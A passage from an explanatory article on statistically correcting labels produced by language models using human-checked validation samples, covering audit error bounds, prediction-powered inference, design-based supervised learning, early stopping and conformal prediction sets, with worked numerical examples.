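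Loan screening is harder because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The lender also makes many similar decisions, and applicants with the same finances have a right to expect the same treatment. It can at least have a person review every applicant whose score is near the cut-off, since another run of the model is most likely to reverse those decisions.

A model's recommendations for cancer treatment are least stable in borderline cases, when doctors most want help. A doctor could ask for the strongest argument for each treatment, and the facts that would favour one over the other, instead of a recommendation. The answers would still vary from run to run, but the patient's treatment would no longer depend on which recommendation happened to come up. A patient who fears a long recovery more than a recurrence could also say so before anyone decides.

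## Can human checks put a limit on the error?

Researchers need labels from outside the model to measure how often its answers are all wrong, because comparing the answers with each other can't show this. In a validation sample, they pick items at random, have people label them, and compare those labels with the model's. Because the items are picked at random, the comparison also provides evidence about the items nobody checked.

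### A simple audit

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. If the model's true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of labels checked gives nearly the same limit. With three errors in 300, the limit would be about 2.6%. Without any human checks, the limit stays at 100%, even if the model repeats each label 300 times.

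This limit holds only for the configuration that produced the labels and the population from which the sample came. It also applies only to the overall error rate. With a 1% error rate on 10,000 posts, there would be 100 errors, and if they were all in one group of 500 posts, that group's error rate would be 20%.

### Correcting an average

Many models make too many errors for such a limit to be useful, but a researcher who knows which way the errors lean can correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from an equation that is true however bad the model is:

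average human label = average model label + average (human label − model label)

The researcher estimates the average model label from all the items, which is cheap, and the average difference from the validation sample.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as offensive. People and the model both label another 500 random posts from the same source. In this validation sample, the model labels 32% as offensive and people label 26%, so the corrected estimate is 30 + (26 − 32), or 24%. This is lower than the human figure because the model labeled a larger share of posts as offensive in the sample than in the 10,000. The sample probably happened to include a slightly higher share of offensive posts.

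With N items that only the model labels and n in the validation sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of model labels / N + variance of differences / n)

The variance of the model's labels is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. If the two sets of labels differ on 14% of the 500 posts, the variance of the differences is 0.14 − 0.06², or 0.1364. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.21/10,000 + 0.1364/500), or 3.4 percentage points.

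| Labels used | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Human only | 26% | ±3.8 points |
| Both, corrected | 24% | ±3.4 points |

The model-only estimate has the smallest margin but is the most misleading, because its margin covers only the random variation in which posts were sampled. The correction improves on human labels alone about as much as adding 155 human labels would. Having the model label a million more posts would hardly help, because the differences in the validation sample alone contribute a margin of 3.2 points.

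For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average at any sample size. A small validation sample therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities.

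### When the model adds more noise than information

The correction can also make an estimate less precise. If the labels in the example differed on 20% of posts instead of 14%, the margin would be 4.0 points, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average over all items − model average in the validation sample)

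A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for choosing it:

λ = N/(N + n) × covariance of human and model labels / variance of model labels

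In the example, λ is about 0.60, and the estimate becomes 24.8%, plus or minus 2.9 points. The model's labels now add as much precision as about 370 extra human labels would, instead of 155. The weighted estimate is at least as precise as human labels alone when the sample is adequate, but a very small sample may make the weight very inaccurate.

How much the model helps also depends on what the researcher is measuring. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses a related correction, finds that corrected model labels beat human labels only under some conditions. The advantage is greatest when the model is accurate and the true share is close to 50%.

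### Correcting a comparison or a regression

Correcting an average doesn't always correct a comparison. In the earlier example of two equally hostile parties, the model got the overall share of hostile speeches exactly right, so this correction would change nothing, and Party B would still look 8 points more hostile.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which corrects each document before the researcher compares groups or runs a regression:

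corrected value = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the language model's label and known facts such as the speaker's party. Y is the human label, R is 1 if people labelled the document and 0 if they didn't, and π is the document's probability of entering the validation sample. The predictions come from a separate statistical model, which the researcher trains on part of the validation sample and applies to other documents, so that no document's own human label affects its prediction.

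Suppose the researcher draws 500 of 10,000 speeches, so π is 0.05. For one speech g is 0.8, but people would say it is not hostile, so Y is 0. If the speech is not sampled, its corrected value is 0.8. If it is sampled, the value is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8), or −15.2. The average over all possible draws is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = 0, which is the human label, even though −15.2 looks absurd for a single speech. The average equals the human label for any value of g, so a poor model makes the regression less precise without biasing it.

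The calculation fails if π is wrong. Suppose research assistants preferred speeches that looked difficult, and this one really had a 10% chance of selection. The average would then be −0.8 instead of 0. Researchers may sample difficult speeches more often, but they must draw them at random and record the probabilities. Every document also needs some chance of selection. If sarcastic speeches could never enter the sample, researchers could not learn from it how the model handles sarcasm.

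In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the method on 18 real datasets. The table shows three of these. For each, they estimated how common each category was among about 500 texts, using 100 human labels and an older open model, Flan-UL2. The errors are in percentage points.

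| Task | Model's accuracy | Typical error, model only | Typical error, human only | Typical error, corrected | Model-only intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% |

For emotion, the uncorrected labels came closest to the truth, but a researcher couldn't have known this without the human labels. A third of the model-only intervals for emotion still didn't contain the truth. The corrected intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time in all three tasks. For toxicity, the model was so inaccurate that its labels added almost nothing to the 100 human labels.

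A regression usually needs more human labels than a single percentage does. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on regressions with four explanatory variables. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than expert labels alone. The team could not explain why or identify anything about the dataset that would have predicted it. A researcher should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, especially since Baumann and colleagues found that corrections which prevent false positives can miss many real effects.

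### When people make mistakes too

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) considers a common arrangement in which two people label the validation sample and an expert reviews part of it. Its method uses the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's labels.

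They simulated 50,000 items, of which people labelled about 5,000. Whether they treated the human coders' majority vote as the truth or used a simpler method, they understated a regression slope of 1 by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% intervals contained the right value. The coders tended to make the same mistakes on difficult items, so voting could not remove those mistakes. Yet the majority votes gave the overall share of positive items to within 1 percentage point on average.

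The two-step correction removed nearly all the bias. It also had a typical error 10% to 17% lower than using the expert's labels alone, except when the model was weak, the coders were unreliable and the expert made few decisions. Chew and Williams recommend that the expert review mostly items on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, because both may be wrong. If the expert is biased, the final estimate will be too.

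### Keeping the model's probabilities

Researchers usually save only the label a model rates most likely, so a post it rates 51% likely to be offensive looks the same as one it rates 99% likely. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give a probability for every category when labelling news sentences, online comments and reports of protests.

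With human correction, using the probabilities instead of the labels reduced the error of the regressions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The reduction was 3.4% to 20.8% with a correction like prediction-powered inference and 0.6% to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning. The second method gains less, perhaps because it already uses the human labels to estimate how reliable each category is. Without human correction, the probabilities reduced the error in only five of the nine combinations.

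Whether the simpler correction was worth using depended on the probabilities. With plain labels and no tuned weight, its error on comments and protests was higher than that of the human labels alone for all three models. Using probabilities brought its error on protests below that of the human labels for every model.

On protests, however, uncorrected labels from all three models came closer to the human result than any corrected ones did. Correction protects against harmful model errors, but it loses some precision when the errors happen to be harmless. On the news sentences, correction by design-based supervised learning reduced the error in Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3.

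### Stopping early

An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for calculating it after every few labels and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough or excludes zero. If a researcher calculates one at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is about 19%, not 5%.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so a researcher can stop checking at any time, for any reason. The method also learns which items are worth checking, but gives every item at least a small chance of selection.

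Researchers used a method that allows early stopping to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Reaching an interval 10 percentage points wide took about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. The option to stop early still requires more labels than fixing the sample size in advance. The model agreed with people about 62% of the time, and at that rate a fixed sample of about 360 human labels would give an equally narrow interval, without using a model at all.

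In Gao and colleagues' simulations, checking the items on which several models disagreed was much worse than checking items at random. The most useful items to check are those whose human label is hardest to predict, and models can agree on a label even when people would dispute it. The method assumes that the human labels contain no errors and that the population doesn't change during the audit.

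### What the margin of error leaves out

Comparing groups takes many more labels than estimating one percentage. Suppose the 500 human labels and 10,000 model labels in the offensive-posts example were split equally between two groups, and the error patterns were similar in both. The margin for the difference between the groups would be about 6.7 points, so a true difference of 5 points would usually go undetected. Halving the margin would take more than four times as many human labels.

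The correction also adjusts the estimate towards what human labellers would say, which depends on how the researcher asks them. In the tweet experiment by Reiter and colleagues, the share of tweets that people called offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points between versions of the questionnaire. That is about as large as the whole margin of error in the example, which doesn't include this variation. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models at all for concepts on which experts disagree for good reasons. A validation sample can't settle what counts as offensive, but two samples labelled under different definitions would show how much the answer depends on the definition.

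The guarantee no longer holds if the model version, the prompt or the posts themselves change. Providers sometimes update models without notice, so a project that labels posts every month should have people label a fresh random sample each time. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues also requires that the model's labels don't depend on the validation sample. If a researcher keeps whichever of 20 prompts agrees best with the 500 human labels, the correction will probably be too small, so the researcher needs a separate set of human labels for choosing the prompt.

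Correcting the average, even perfectly, doesn't change the individual labels. In the example, the model wrongly called 10% of the posts offensive and missed another 4%. Since it called 32% offensive, people would disagree with nearly a third of those labels. The corrected 24% is suitable for a report on how common offensive posts are, but a platform that removed every post the model flagged would still remove the wrongly flagged posts and leave up the offensive ones the model missed.

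### Conformal prediction for single answers

For individual items, conformal prediction replaces the model's answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard procedure. The researcher scores how badly the model did on each item in the validation sample, for example by taking 1 minus the probability the model gave to the human label. The researcher then uses these scores to set a cut-off for which answers to keep for new items.

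With 99 validation items and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.75. For each new tweet, the researcher keeps every label that the model gives a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives "offensive" 60%, "neutral" 30% and "hateful" 10%, the set is "offensive or neutral". If it gives "offensive" 95%, the set contains only that label.

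This works because a new tweet from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so its score has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a set of several labels as a sign of uncertainty, a single label as a sign of confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the item is too unusual to classify.

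The researcher could also base the scores on repeated runs, using the share of runs that give each label. This exposes errors that the model repeats in every run, because the right label never appears and so gets the worst possible score of 1. If this happens on more than about 10% of the validation items, the cut-off rises to 1 and every set contains every label. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are useless because the repeated runs miss the right label too often.

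The 90% is an average over all items. If 80% of tweets are easy and their sets contain the right label 98% of the time, the sets for the other 20% can contain it only 58% of the time and the average will still be 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that no method can guarantee exactly 90% for each prompt from a limited sample without strong assumptions.

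Guarantees are possible for broad categories. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes how to get one for each label by calculating a separate cut-off from the validation items with that label, which requires enough examples of each. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) tested a standard method on questions about inventions and landmarks. The method met its target for the two topics combined but not for each topic separately. A version that adapts to the prompt came close to the target on both.

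Users may also misread the sets that contain a single label. If half of all sets have one label and are right 80% of the time, and the other half list every label and are always right, the sets are right 90% of the time overall. Someone who acts only when the set has one label will be wrong one time in five.

As with the other methods, the new items must come from the same population as the validation sample. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that this often isn't true in practice, and that some conformal methods fail badly when the populations differ even slightly. A hospital that calculates its cut-off from last year's patients has no guarantee that the limit on error will hold for this year's patients.

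Free text has no fixed list of labels, so *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) treats an answer as a collection of claims and removes the doubtful ones. The method guarantees that, in at least a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. An answer with every claim removed also meets that standard, so anyone comparing such methods also needs to measure how much useful text remains.
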